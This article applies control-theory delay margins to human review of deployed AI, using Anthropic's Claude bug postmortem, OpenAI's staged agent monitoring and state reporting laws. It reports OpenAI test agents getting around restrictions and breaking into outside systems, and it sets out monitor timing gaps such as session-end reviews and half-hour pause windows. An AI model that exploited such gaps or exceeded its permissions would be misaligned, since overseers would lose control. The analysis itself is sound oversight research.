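# Does faster human review make AI deployment less stable? What delay margins in control theory predict

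## What is a delay margin?

The delay margin of a feedback loop is how much extra delay the loop can have before it becomes unstable. The term comes from control theory, the branch of engineering and applied mathematics that deals with keeping a changing system near a chosen state, such as an aircraft on its heading or a power grid at its frequency. A feedback loop is a cycle in which a person or device observes a system's behaviour and uses the observation to change that behaviour.

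Companies that deploy AI systems run such loops too. They monitor what a model does in use, people review the cases that seem wrong, and engineers change the model or the rules around it. The human steps take time, and developers have reasons to want them to be faster. Control theory is relevant to whether speeding them up also makes the loop more stable, because it explains how a late correction can make a stable loop oscillate or diverge.

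### A shower that responds late

The introduction to Laurent Lessard's course notes on control begins with someone adjusting a shower. One method is to set the knob where it worked yesterday and wait. This is called open-loop control, and it goes wrong when conditions change, such as when the supply is colder in winter or someone flushes a toilet. The other method, closed-loop control, is to feel the water, compare its temperature with the one wanted, and turn the knob to reduce the difference, which is called the error. The gain is how strongly the loop corrects for a given observed error, so a bather with a higher gain turns the knob further in response to the same error.

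A long pipe between the tap and the shower head can make a bather overcorrect the temperature, as *The shower equation* (Budd, 2021) describes. The water is cold, so the bather turns up the heat. Nothing happens at first because the hot water is still in the pipe, so the bather turns it up further. The water then arrives too hot, and the bather turns the heat down too far, because the effect of this correction is also still in the pipe. The overcorrection is caused by the delay (or lag), which is the time between a change in the system and the moment a correction based on it takes effect.

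FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the companion page to a control textbook by Karl Åström and Richard Murray, gives a working definition of stability in which "bounded disturbances give bounded errors". A slightly stricter definition is more useful for the loops here, where a loop is stable if a disturbance dies out. The stability edge is the boundary beyond which disturbances grow or keep oscillating. FBSwiki lists instability among the drawbacks of feedback, and the shower shows why. If nobody touches the knob, the water may stay at the wrong temperature all morning, but it won't swing between cold and scalding, because the corrections cause those swings.

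High gain and delay together can make a feedback loop unstable. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Stability*, a textbook chapter on electronic feedback, explains that delay in a high-gain loop makes it correct too much, and if the overcorrection is larger than the original error, the loop is unstable. The swings then grow until something physical stops them, such as the knob reaching the end of its travel. After that, the unstable system either sticks at its limit or oscillates at a constant size.

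### What a delay does to a wave

To put a number on this, engineers look at how a loop responds to waves of different frequencies. Any disturbance is a mixture of slow and fast waves, and a pure delay outputs each one τ seconds later. If the input is sin(ωt), where ω is the frequency in radians per second (a full cycle is 2π radians), the output is sin(ω(t − τ)), which is sin(ωt − ωτ). The wave keeps the same height, but its phase, meaning its position within the cycle, falls behind by ωτ radians.

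That slip is proportional to frequency. For a temperature wave that takes ten minutes to complete a cycle, a ten-second delay is a sixtieth of the cycle, or 6 degrees of phase, so the correction is still nearly on time. For a wave with a twenty-second cycle, the same delay is half a cycle, so the correction for the coldest moment arrives at the hottest one and makes it hotter.

Suppose we cut the loop at one point, feed in a wave, and compare it with the wave that comes back. In a typical loop, slow waves come back larger, because the loop corrects strongly for slow drift, and fast waves come back smaller. At a frequency in between, called the crossover frequency, ω_c, the wave comes back the same size. The loop also flips the wave's sign, because a correction opposes the error, and this flip is equivalent to half a cycle of lag. If the rest of the loop adds another half cycle at ω_c, the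 returning wave lines up with the original and can sustain itself without outside input. The loop is then exactly at the edge of stability.

The phase margin is the extra lag, at the crossover frequency, that would bring a stable loop to that point. In Lessard's chapter *Stability margins*, it is 180 degrees plus the phase at crossover, where a lag counts as a negative phase. A loop that lags by 120 degrees at crossover therefore has a phase margin of 60 degrees. Mirkin's *Introduction to Control (00340040) lecture no. 10* gives 45 to 60 degrees as a rule of thumb for an adequate phase margin.

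The delay margin follows in two steps. Add a delay τ to a stable loop. Since a delay leaves the size of every wave alone, the crossover frequency stays where it was; but the lag at that frequency grows by ω_c·τ. The loop reaches the stability edge when this added lag has used up the phase margin, so

delay margin = phase margin (in radians) / crossover frequency.

### Same phase margin, a hundredfold difference

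It is tempting to think that the phase margin alone measures how much delay a loop can take. Mirkin shows that it doesn't with a pair of loops:

L₁(s) = √2/(10s + 1) and L₂(s) = √2/(0.1s + 1).

These expressions are transfer functions, which describe how a loop changes a wave of any frequency. Replacing s with jω, where j is the square root of −1, gives a complex number whose length is the ratio of the returning wave's amplitude to the original's and whose angle is the phase. The two loops differ only in speed. The first takes about ten seconds to respond to a change, and the second takes about a tenth of a second.

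For L₁ the length is √2/√(1 + 100ω²), which equals 1 when ω is 0.1 radians per second. The angle there is −45 degrees, leaving a phase margin of 135 degrees, or 0.75π radians. For L₂ the same arithmetic gives a crossover frequency of 10 and, once more, an angle of −45 degrees and a phase margin of 0.75π. Plotted as curves in the complex plane, the two are identical. Their delay margins are not:

| Loop | Phase margin | Crossover frequency | Delay margin |
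|---|---|---|---|
| √2/(10s + 1) | 0.75π | 0.1 rad/s | 23.562 s |
| √2/(0.1s + 1) | 0.75π | 10 rad/s | 0.23562 s |

L₂ is L₁ running a hundred times faster, so all its times, including its delay margin, are a hundred times shorter. A one-second delay would hardly matter to the slow loop but would destabilize the fast one. Whether a delay is too long depends on how quickly the loop acts.

Raising the gain has a similar effect, since a stronger loop still returns waves at full size at frequencies where a weaker one shrinks them. In an exercise in his chapter *Delay and delay margin*, Lessard multiplies a loop's gain by ten. The loop starts with a crossover frequency of 0.5 radians per second and a phase margin of about 100 degrees, which give a delay margin of 3.49 seconds. After the change, the crossover frequency is about 5 radians per second, the phase margin is about 85 degrees, and the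 delay margin is only 0.296 seconds. Nearly all of that loss comes from the higher crossover frequency.

### When the formula holds

Mirkin (2024), in *Time Delays in Control Systems*, attaches three conditions to the formula: the loop must be stable without the delay, it must have only one crossover frequency, and it must return very fast waves smaller than they went in. Breaking either of the last two can make the formula badly wrong, and Mirkin gives an example of each. In one, the loop √2·s/(s + 1) enlarges very fast waves by a factor of √2. The formula gives a delay margin of about 3.9 seconds, but the true margin is zero, because any delay, however short, puts some sufficiently fast wave in step with itself.

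The other example has three crossover frequencies, at roughly 0.015, 0.746 and 5.239 radians per second. The phase margin is smallest at the slowest crossover, and dividing it by that frequency gives a delay of 121 seconds. The fastest crossover has a larger phase margin, but a much shorter delay is enough to use it up, and the loop becomes unstable at 0.432 seconds. An engineer who checked only the slowest crossover would therefore overestimate the delay margin by a factor of about 280. *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants* (Middleton and Miller, 2007) also sets out the right procedure, which is to do the division at every crossover frequency and keep the smallest answer.

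Loops at the opposite extreme have no crossover. In Lessard's example, a wave never returns at more than half its original size, so it is too weak to sustain itself however late it arrives, and the delay margin is infinite. The weak feedback that makes this loop safe from delay also limits how much it can correct.

The delay margin marks the first loss of stability, but some loops become stable again at longer delays. One of Mirkin's examples is stable for delays up to about 0.25 seconds, unstable from there to about 3.78, and stable again until about 5.60. Standard software reports the delay margin alongside the phase margin and the gain margin (the factor by which the gain can change before the loop loses stability), and each margin tests only one kind of change. *Stability Analysis*, MathWorks' documentation for one such package, correctly treats small margins as a sign of fragile stability,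 but large margins don't rule it out. Mirkin's lecture includes a loop whose gain and phase margins are both infinite but which passes very close to the critical point, so a small change in gain and phase together could make it unstable.

### A model with one variable

Most of the reasoning about delay needs nothing more elaborate than Budd's shower equation, written here with x for the error:

x'(t) = −k·x(t − τ).

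The left side is the rate at which the error is changing now. The right side is the error τ seconds ago, multiplied by the gain k, with a minus sign because the correction opposes the error. The bather keeps turning the tap for as long as the water feels wrong, but the temperature the bather feels was set τ seconds earlier.

Without its delay, this loop has the transfer function k/s, so a wave of frequency ω comes back at k/ω times its size and a quarter of a cycle late. The crossover frequency is therefore k and the phase margin is π/2. Dividing the phase margin by the crossover frequency gives the critical delay, π/(2k), which is the total delay at which the loop loses stability. A loop with delay τ is stable as long as k·τ is below π/2, about 1.57, and its delay margin is π/(2k) − τ.

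Mathematicians reach the same limit by studying the equation itself. *Stability conditions for scalar delay differential equations with a nondelay term* (2016) gives it as the sharp condition for stability at any gain. Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, sets the gain to 1 and adds a second threshold within the stable range. For delays up to 1/e, about 0.37, an error that starts out constant fades without changing sign. Between 1/e and π/2, the error always overshoots zero repeatedly, but the swings die out. At exactly π/2, the swings can continue indefinitely, with each full cycle taking four times the delay. Above π/2, they grow.

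As an illustration, suppose k is 0.1 per second, so the bather removes a tenth of the felt error each second. The critical delay is then 15.7 seconds. We can compare three lengths of pipe, starting each time with an error that has been constant at 100 for some time.

| Delay | k·τ | What happens to an error of 100 | Delay margin left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 0.3 | Falls smoothly, to about 10 after 15 s | 12.7 s |
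| 10 s | 1 | Overshoots to −50 at 20 s, returns to +24 at about 43 s, and so on down | 5.7 s |
| 16 s | 1.6 | Swings to −110 at 26 s, then +113 at 58 s, and keeps growing | None |

A three-second delay is harmless. The loop settles a little faster than it would with no delay, because the correction responds to an older and larger error. With no delay, the error would still be about 22 after fifteen seconds. With a ten-second delay, the overshoot is obvious, but each swing is slightly less than half the one before, so the water eventually settles.

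With a delay of sixteen seconds, the swings grow slowly. Each cycle takes about 64 seconds and ends roughly 5 per cent larger than it began, so the swings take about fourteen minutes to double. The delay margin is mathematically exact, but a person who watched two or three cycles would have trouble telling this loop from one with a delay of 15.4 seconds, whose swings shrink by about 5 per cent a cycle.

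The simple equation correctly describes the cause of the swings but should not be expected to forecast them. Haskovec notes that it is the linear approximation to many nonlinear models in biology and physics, so it describes how a more complicated system behaves close to its target but may not describe how it behaves far away. Budd connects versions of the equation to the El Niño cycle, where the delay is the time ocean currents take to cross the Pacific and return, and to the control of Covid-19, where measures took time to work and infections took days to show. He adds that the El Niño version has extra nonlinear terms that make the behaviour chaotic.

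It also leaves out errors that grow by themselves. If the bather lets go of the knob, x stays put, but some processes get worse when left alone. Middleton and Miller proved that if the uncorrected error grows like e^(at), no linear controller with fixed settings can achieve a delay margin above 2/a, which is a little under three times the error's doubling time. A process that settles by itself has no such ceiling, since a controller that does nothing is safe at any delay. A process that runs away needs correction strong enough to stop the growth.

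### The question in these terms

Let x be how far a deployed AI system's behaviour has strayed from what its developer wants. The correction loop is the process that finds and reduces faults in the system. In this loop, k is how strongly the developer corrects a fault of a given size, and τ is the total time from the fault to a working correction. Part of τ is review latency, the time a case spends waiting for and receiving human judgement. These symbols describe the structure of the problem, not measurements of any company.

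When a developer speeds up human review, the delay τ gets smaller. The loop may then be closer to instability or further from it, depending on what else the speed-up changes, starting with the gain k. The result also depends on how well an equation with constant gain and delay describes reviewers who notice that the pace of their work has changed.

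## Where does time pass between an AI fault and its correction?

Much of the time between an AI fault and its correction can pass before review begins. Someone has to notice the fault, and engineers may then need days to find its cause. Review latency is only part of the delay τ, so halving it could nearly halve τ or hardly change it, depending on how long the other steps take.

### The steps of the loop

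*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) models human oversight of AI as a feedback loop, or "cybernetic control loop". The paper is partly a response to laws such as the EU's AI Act, whose Article 14 requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. In the loop, overseers monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene. In one example, an AI tool looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist notices a wrong result, judges that it endangers the patient, decides to override it and changes the report.

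Several of these loops can run at once, at different speeds. The radiologist corrects one report on the spot. A developer who follows the tool's results over days or weeks may retrain it, and a hospital's compliance officer may demand retraining because of what patients have reported.

Gaube and colleagues discuss time only in words. They note that late information makes monitoring worse, and their template for documenting an oversight arrangement covers how often people monitor and intervene. The main text has no symbol for delay or gain and no condition for stability. These omissions are reasonable in a tool for assigning duties, but they mean that a loop that takes a minute would have the same diagram as one that takes a month.

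The time between a warning sign and the failure that may follow it is a deadline, which is different from a delay margin. If the sign appears ten minutes before the failure and the loop takes thirty minutes to respond, the correction comes too late even if the loop is stable.

To put delay into the picture, it helps to split the loop into smaller steps.

| Step | Error | Gain | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
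| Fault occurs | Behaviour moves away from what the developer wants | None yet | τ starts here |
| Detection | Monitors, tests or users give an estimate of the error | Share of the fault that they pick up | Time until the signal stands out from the noise |
| Sorting by severity | Staff or software rank the estimate | Zero for anything below the cutoff | Time until someone ranks the case |
| Human judgement | A reviewer decides whether the fault is real | Size of the correction the reviewer orders | Review latency |
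| Fix or rollback | The real error shrinks | Share of the fault that the change removes | Time to diagnose, build, test and roll out |
| Check | Staff measure what remains | Affects the next correction | Part of τ only if the fix has to wait for it |

The loop can respond only to the error it observes, which may be a poor estimate of the real one. A monitor that catches half of a model's harmful answers halves the gain, because the same real error then leads to half as much correction. A better monitor may therefore both shorten the delay, by finding faults sooner, and raise the gain, by finding more of them.

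A step that passes on a fraction g of the error after a time τ has the transfer function g·e^(−sτ), so the gains of successive steps multiply and their delays add. Suppose, using invented numbers, that monitors catch 60 per cent of a fault's occurrences, reviewers confirm 90 per cent of those, and the fix removes 80 per cent of what the reviewers confirm. The loop then corrects 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 43 per cent, of the error. If detection takes ten days, sorting one, judgement one and the fix three, the correction arrives after fifteen days. Cutting judgement to an hour would reduce the total to about fourteen days, while halving the detection time would reduce it to ten.

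A test that engineers run before releasing a fix delays the fix and so lengthens τ. A check after release doesn't delay a correction that is already working, but it supplies the observation for the next one. If staff check before the fix has taken effect, they may correct a second time for an error that is about to disappear, like the bather who turns the tap again while the hot water is still in the pipe.

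The one-variable equation makes every correction proportional to the error. This roughly describes adjusting a safety filter, which developers can make slightly or much stricter. But a rollback restores an earlier version, so it removes the whole change whether the fault affected one request in a hundred or one in five.

### Before release, after release, and while the system waits

Developers go through the same steps before release, on a model that only their own staff and testers use. A slow review then mainly postpones the launch. After release, users are exposed to the fault for as long as the loop takes. Many developers add a stage in between, releasing each change first to a small "canary" group of users or servers, so that a fault still reaches users, but fewer of them.

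Models that can run code and use tools can do damage during training and testing, so OpenAI's newest monitoring covers training runs and evaluations as well as deployed models. For these models, whether the system keeps acting while someone reviews it matters more than whether it has been released.

The system waits for the decision in a blocking review but carries on in a non-blocking one. OpenAI has described a blocking monitor that follows everything a long-running agent does in a session and can pause the session if the agent seems to be getting around a restriction. The user then looks at what happened and can let the work continue if it was a false alarm.

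Time spent waiting for a blocking review mostly doesn't count in the stability calculation, because the AI pauses until the reviewer decides. If nothing changes during the pause, the reviewer's information stays current, and a slow decision means less work gets done.

The delay of a non-blocking review is better measured in the system's actions than in minutes. For example, an agent that takes 20 actions a minute will take 600 more during a half-hour review, while a newer agent that takes 200 a minute will take 6,000. The reviewer is no slower than before, but the loop now has the same problem as the faster of the two loops in the previous section, which could tolerate only a hundredth of the delay that the slower one could.

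Pausing one session also leaves the fault in the model, where it can appear in every other session. And some systems can't be paused safely. In Gaube and colleagues' air traffic example, controllers use AI to predict traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead. They can't stop the aircraft while they consider whether the prediction is right, so they have to review it as they work.

### OpenAI's two half-hours

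OpenAI has published target times for some of these steps. In March 2026 the company described a monitor for its staff's coding agents that reviewed sessions within 30 minutes of their completion. OpenAI was aiming to review them in close to real time.

Measuring review time from the end of a session can hide a long delay. Suppose an agent does something wrong ten minutes into a four-hour session. A monitor that finishes its review half an hour after the session ends has met its target, but it has found the fault four hours and twenty minutes late, and it can't stop anything the agent did in between.

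OpenAI set out a different arrangement in August, after its agents had broken into outside systems during testing. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring in stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the word fragment a language model produces at each step. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing in this system.

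If the activity looks like a violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Assuming the second half-hour starts with the page, the two targets together allow about an hour between the first flag and a pause. They don't cover the time before the detectors pick up the problem or the time needed to repair it. Pausing an agent prevents it from doing further harm but leaves the model that drives it as faulty as before. The half-hour targets apply to the short loop that stops the activity, not the longer one that fixes the cause.

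The default pause matters more than the exact number of minutes because it turns a non-blocking review into a blocking one after half an hour. Without it, unsure reviewers can keep investigating while the agent keeps acting, so the hardest cases have the longest delay. The rule also raises the gain, since the teams will pause some activity that later turns out to be harmless. It still depends on people to carry it out. OpenAI says they are "expected to pause the activity", which is weaker than an automatic stop.

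The August arrangement also expanded what OpenAI monitors. The company had focused its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on frontier training runs, and hadn't covered every run that involved tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, one of its model lines. After deciding on 7 August that the more capable Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools. For a run that nobody monitored before, this is a larger change than any reduction in review latency, because the old monitoring loop had zero gain there.

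OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used to run the models it monitors, although the figure varies a lot between workloads. Much of that extra computing power goes towards faster and wider detection. A developer that put the same resources into more reviewers would shorten a different part of the delay.

### Three Claude bugs, step by step

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives a detailed public account of what can happen in practice, as opposed to what a developer hopes for when it sets targets. It covers three faults in Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, from August and September 2025, and traces them to the infrastructure that runs the models.

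The first bug sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. The second, caused by a wrong setting, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare, so an answer to an English question might contain Thai characters. The third was in a compiler, the software that turns code into instructions for a chip, and sometimes made the model miss the most probable next token.

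| Bug | Fault enters | Fix or rollback | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | 4 September | 30 days |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | 2 September | 8 days |
| Compiler, Haiku 3.5 model | 25 or 26 August | 4 September | 9 or 10 days |
| Compiler, Opus 3 model | 25 or 26 August | 12 September | 17 or 18 days |

(Anthropic gives both dates for the start of the compiler bug.)

The routing bug took the longest to correct, and detection took up most of its thirty days. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic had trouble telling these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks or more after the bug appeared. Engineers deployed a fix by 4 September. The rollout to Anthropic's own platforms and Google's cloud service took another twelve days, until 16 September, and the rollout on Amazon's service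 was still under way when the company published its account.

Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records the final check. In the 12 September entry, the company reported that it had deployed mitigations for all the root causes and was continuing to monitor them. It declared the incident resolved five days later. Those five days came after the corrections, so they don't count towards the correction delay.

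The main delay appears to have come from a lack of evidence rather than from cases waiting for human approval. People had to judge whether the complaints pointed to a real fault, but Anthropic's tests hadn't picked up the loss of quality, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The three bugs also overlapped and had different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules added to the delay by limiting when engineers could look at users' conversations, especially those that users hadn't submitted as feedback. These limits are deliberate, and removing them would reduce users' privacy.

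Even if approving the routing fix had taken a full day (a hypothetical figure), doing it in an hour would have shortened the thirty-day delay by about 3 per cent. Anthropic's announced remedies fit this reading. They include more sensitive tests, continuous testing on the live systems and better debugging tools, all of which make faults quicker to find and diagnose.

The routing bug also shows why a single fixed τ is a simplification. It affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers increased that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, although staff didn't immediately connect them with the traffic change. Anthropic says it investigated because of the growing frequency and persistence of complaints. A small error can therefore stay hidden for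 longer than a large one, so the delay depends partly on the error itself, which the simple delay equation can't represent.

An attempt to correct an earlier fault exposed the compiler bug. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its software for one type of chip sometimes dropped the most probable token, and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code, believed they had removed the root cause, and took the workaround out. The workaround had been hiding a second fault, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. This fault appeared or disappeared depending on factors such as which operations had run just before and whether debugging tools were on.

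Anthropic sometimes acted before it had a complete diagnosis. It could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the change there as a precaution. Like OpenAI's default pause, this shortens the delay by letting people correct a fault before they are sure of it. It works best when the correction takes little effort and is easy to undo.

This is one incident, and the faults were in the infrastructure rather than in what the models had learned to do. A fault that requires retraining could take far longer to repair. Where automated monitors flag thousands of cases and each one waits for a person to review it, review latency could well be the largest part of the delay. Human reviewers can also let a fault through, however quickly they work. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), on-call staff investigated an alert about OpenAI's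 test agents on 27 June and decided that the evaluation could continue, weeks before the agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

The slow response to the Claude bugs did harm by leaving the faults in place. About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The bugs didn't produce the growing swings of an unstable loop either, and a shorter delay would have reduced the harm whether or not the loop was close to instability.

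### Legal deadlines and the slower outer loop

Governments run a feedback loop around the developer's own. They learn about incidents from reports and can respond by changing the requirements for developers. Two American states have set deadlines for those reports.

California's SB 53 gives a developer of frontier models 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the text published by Counsel Stack, a legal research site. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

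New York will have a shorter general deadline of 72 hours under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, with the same 24-hour limit for imminent danger. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm.

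In both states, the reporting period starts only once the developer knows about the incident. California's starts at discovery. New York's starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. The reasonable-belief trigger makes it harder to put off the deadline by taking a long time to reach a formal conclusion. But if a fault went unnoticed for three weeks, as the routing bug did, the 72 hours would not start during those weeks.

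The Claude bugs wouldn't have been reportable in New York anyway, and most everyday faults never enter this outer loop, because they don't meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident. The definition covers catastrophic harm, as well as death or injury resulting from a model that has escaped control or from the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). It also covers a model that deceives its developer to undermine monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

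A report doesn't correct the fault either. The New York office that receives it must review it and may pass it to other parts of government. From 1 January 2028 the office must also publish a yearly report with anonymised information about incidents and any changes to the law it recommends. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists a similar annual report on critical safety incidents from the Office of Emergency Services to the legislature, first due on 1 January 2027. A developer might report an incident within three days, but legislators who rely on the yearly report could hear about it many months later, and a new law would take even longer.

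A one-year delay alone doesn't make the outer loop unstable. The following figures illustrate the one-variable model's limit, 1.57 divided by the delay, and are not estimates for any company or government.

| Total delay | Highest stable gain |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 157 per cent of the observed error per hour |
| 30 days | About 5 per cent per day |
| 1 year | About 0.4 per cent per day |

A legislature could exceed the limit for a one-year delay if it rewrote its rules after every annual report without waiting to see the effects of the previous rewrite.

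## Does cutting the delay move a system toward instability?

In the standard case, cutting the delay moves a system away from instability. If the gain stays the same, each hour a developer cuts from the delay adds an hour to the delay margin.

Suppose the one-variable loop has a gain k of 0.1 per hour and a delay of 10 hours (both numbers are invented). The critical delay is π/(2 × 0.1), or 15.7 hours, which leaves a margin of 5.7 hours. If faster review cuts the delay to 5 hours, the margin grows to 10.7 hours, because the critical delay depends only on the gain. The loop also swings less. A long-standing error of 100 overshoots to −50 before it settles with the ten-hour delay, but only to about −4 with the five-hour delay.

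Cutting the delay moves the system away from instability, at least in loops like this one, so it is a mistake to cite delay margins as a warning against faster human review. The same is true for any loop that meets Mirkin's three conditions for the delay-margin formula.

The mistake may come from calling a loop "fast" both when its corrections arrive soon and when they are strong. Of the two, only strong corrections shrink the delay margin. A team that speeds up its reviews and also raises the gain could still end up with a smaller margin because of the higher gain.

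Cutting the delay from four hours to one would give this loop a larger margin against instability, but errors would fade more slowly. They fade fastest, at about 27 per cent an hour, when the delay is about 3.7 hours, compared with 10 per cent an hour with no delay.

Switching to faster review can also cause a brief disturbance. If cases that start after noon on Monday take five hours, while those already in progress still take ten, corrections from both groups will arrive between 5 p.m. and 10 p.m. The loop will correct about twice as strongly for those five hours, but the effects die out if the loop is stable.

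### Faults that grow by themselves

The standard loop assumes that a fault stays the same size until someone corrects it. Some faults get worse in the meantime. If users discover a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, for example, each of them can pass it on to others. A simple equation for this kind of fault is

x'(t) = a·x(t) − k·x(t − τ),

where a is the rate at which the fault grows when nobody corrects it. Its doubling time is 0.693/a.

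Without a delay, the fault shrinks whenever k is larger than a. To find the critical delay, suppose the loop is exactly at the stability edge, so that x is a wave of constant size with frequency ω. Substituting the wave into the equation gives two conditions, cos(ωτ) = a/k and ω = k·sin(ωτ). Together they make ω equal to √(k² − a²), so the loop is stable if a is below k and

τ < arccos(a/k) / √(k² − a²).

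When a is zero, the right-hand side becomes the familiar π/(2k).

A developer can tolerate a longer delay by choosing a better gain, but only up to a limit. Let θ = arccos(a/k), which lies between 0 and π/2. The condition then becomes a·τ < θ/tan θ. Because tan θ is larger than θ in that range, the right-hand side is always below 1, so no gain can stabilise the loop unless a·τ is below 1.

For a harm that doubles every day, a is 0.693 per day, so the correction has to take effect within 1/a, or 1.44 days (about 35 hours). A delay close to that limit works only if the gain is so close to a that the harm barely shrinks.

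| Gain | Critical delay | Time for the harm to halve if there were no delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × a | 32 hours | 10 days |
| 1.5 × a | 26 hours | 2 days |
| 2 × a | 21 hours | 1 day |
| 3 × a | 15 hours | 12 hours |
| 5 × a | 10 hours | 6 hours |

Correcting too weakly now makes the loop unstable, just as correcting too strongly does. With a delay of one day, the gain has to be between 0.69 and 1.16 per day. Cutting the delay to twelve hours raises the upper limit to 2.7, which gives the developer a range over four times as wide. The case for faster review is stronger here than in the standard loop.

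### Can a cleverer correction wait longer?

The limit of 1/a applies to a loop that responds only to the size of the fault, and a loop that also responds to the fault's trend can tolerate more delay. Suppose we add a second correction, d·x'(t − τ), which is proportional to how fast the fault was growing when someone observed it. If k is only just above a, and d is between 0 and 1, the critical delay rises to nearly (1 + d)/a, so it can approach 2/a but never reach it.

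This is the same 2/a limit that Middleton and Miller proved for linear controllers with fixed settings, and it is about 69 hours for the harm that doubles daily. They show that a controller can get as close to the limit as its designer likes, but don't offer their controller as a practical design because it may have very poor gain and phase margins. Slightly misjudging the strength of the correction could make the system unstable.

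The largest achievable delay margin is smaller when a correction makes things worse before it makes them better, as a rushed patch might. The margin falls to zero as the rate associated with this initial worsening approaches a.

The theorem's limit doesn't apply to every controller. It covers a single controller that has to work at every delay from zero up to the limit, so it suits a developer who doesn't know how long a correction will take. A controller designed for one known delay can in principle exceed that limit by using a model to predict the current size of the fault. But a review team that relied on prediction would need a good model of how the harm spreads, which it probably wouldn't have on the first day of an incident. Middleton and Miller also cite earlier results in which linear controllers with periodically varying settings achieve any delay margin.

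### Respecting the unstable

Gunter Stein, a control engineer at Honeywell, gave a well-known lecture, *Respect the Unstable*, on systems that run away when left alone. He criticised his field for admiring abstract theorems while neglecting their physical consequences (Stein, 1989). In the printed version, Stein (2003) explains that unstable systems are measurably harder to control than stable ones, that their safety depends on the controller working, and that the control holds only for disturbances up to a certain size.

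Stein's example of the first fact is balancing a stick on one hand. A stick of length L falls away from vertical at a rate of √(g/L), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so a short stick falls faster than a long one. He estimates that a person can follow movements of up to about two cycles a second, and he calculates that the task becomes much harder once the stick is shorter than a foot and a half.

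The calculation uses a result by Hendrik Bode about a loop's sensitivity, S, which is the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance at each frequency. Feedback helps where S is below 1 and does harm where S is above 1. For a system with one growing fault, added up over all positive frequencies,

∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = π·a.

For a system that is stable by itself, the total is zero, so improvements at some frequencies are matched by equal worsening at others. A growing fault adds π·a to the total, an amount no design can remove. Stein calls this quantity "dirt" and compares the control engineer to a ditch digger, who can move it but not get rid of it.

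If the loop responds accurately only up to a frequency Ω, nearly all of that amplification has to occur below Ω. Even if the designer spreads it evenly, the loop multiplies disturbances by e^(πa/Ω). This factor is 1.37 when Ω is ten times a, and 23 when Ω equals a.

Stein's rule of thumb is to keep Ω at least ten times as large as a. The X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, fell short of this because its pitch error grew at up to 6 per second and its available bandwidth was about 40 radians per second. The best phase margin in Stein's prototype design was 35 degrees, below the military standard of 45. The aircraft flew under a special exemption and completed 374 test flights without incident.

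The rule can be applied roughly to the harm that doubles daily by treating 1/τ as the highest frequency the review loop can follow. The correction would then have to arrive within about 3.5 hours, instead of the theoretical maximum of 35. Stein had aircraft in mind, so the exact number deserves little weight, but it suggests that a developer working close to the maximum has little safety margin.

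Stein's third fact matters because a review team can remove only a limited number of accounts a day. Suppose moderators can remove at most 100 harmful accounts a day, and the number of accounts doubles daily without them. Once there are more than 144 accounts (100 divided by ln 2), they multiply faster than the moderators can remove them, whatever the gain. If removals begin a day after someone notices the problem, someone has to notice it before there are 72 accounts. With a two-day delay, the threshold is 36, and it halves again with each further day.

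The Chernobyl reactor is Stein's most serious example. At low power it was unstable, because extra steam strengthened the reaction and a stronger reaction made more steam. Stein's estimate of the growth rate implies that power was doubling in less than half a second during the final surge. The control system inserted all three available banks of control rods at full speed, which he called "too little control authority, applied too slowly".

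### If the growth rate doubles

The limit of 1/a also means that a risk growing twice as fast leaves half as much time to respond. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Faster improvement on these tasks doesn't necessarily mean that risk is growing twice as fast.

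*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times the baseline rate from March 2024 to October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the growth rate of the daily-doubling harm rose by the same factor.

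| Increase in growth rate | Longest tolerable delay |
|---|---|
| None | 35 hours |
| 1.1 times | 31 hours |
| 1.4 times | 25 hours |
| 2 times | 17 hours |
| 2.9 times | 12 hours |

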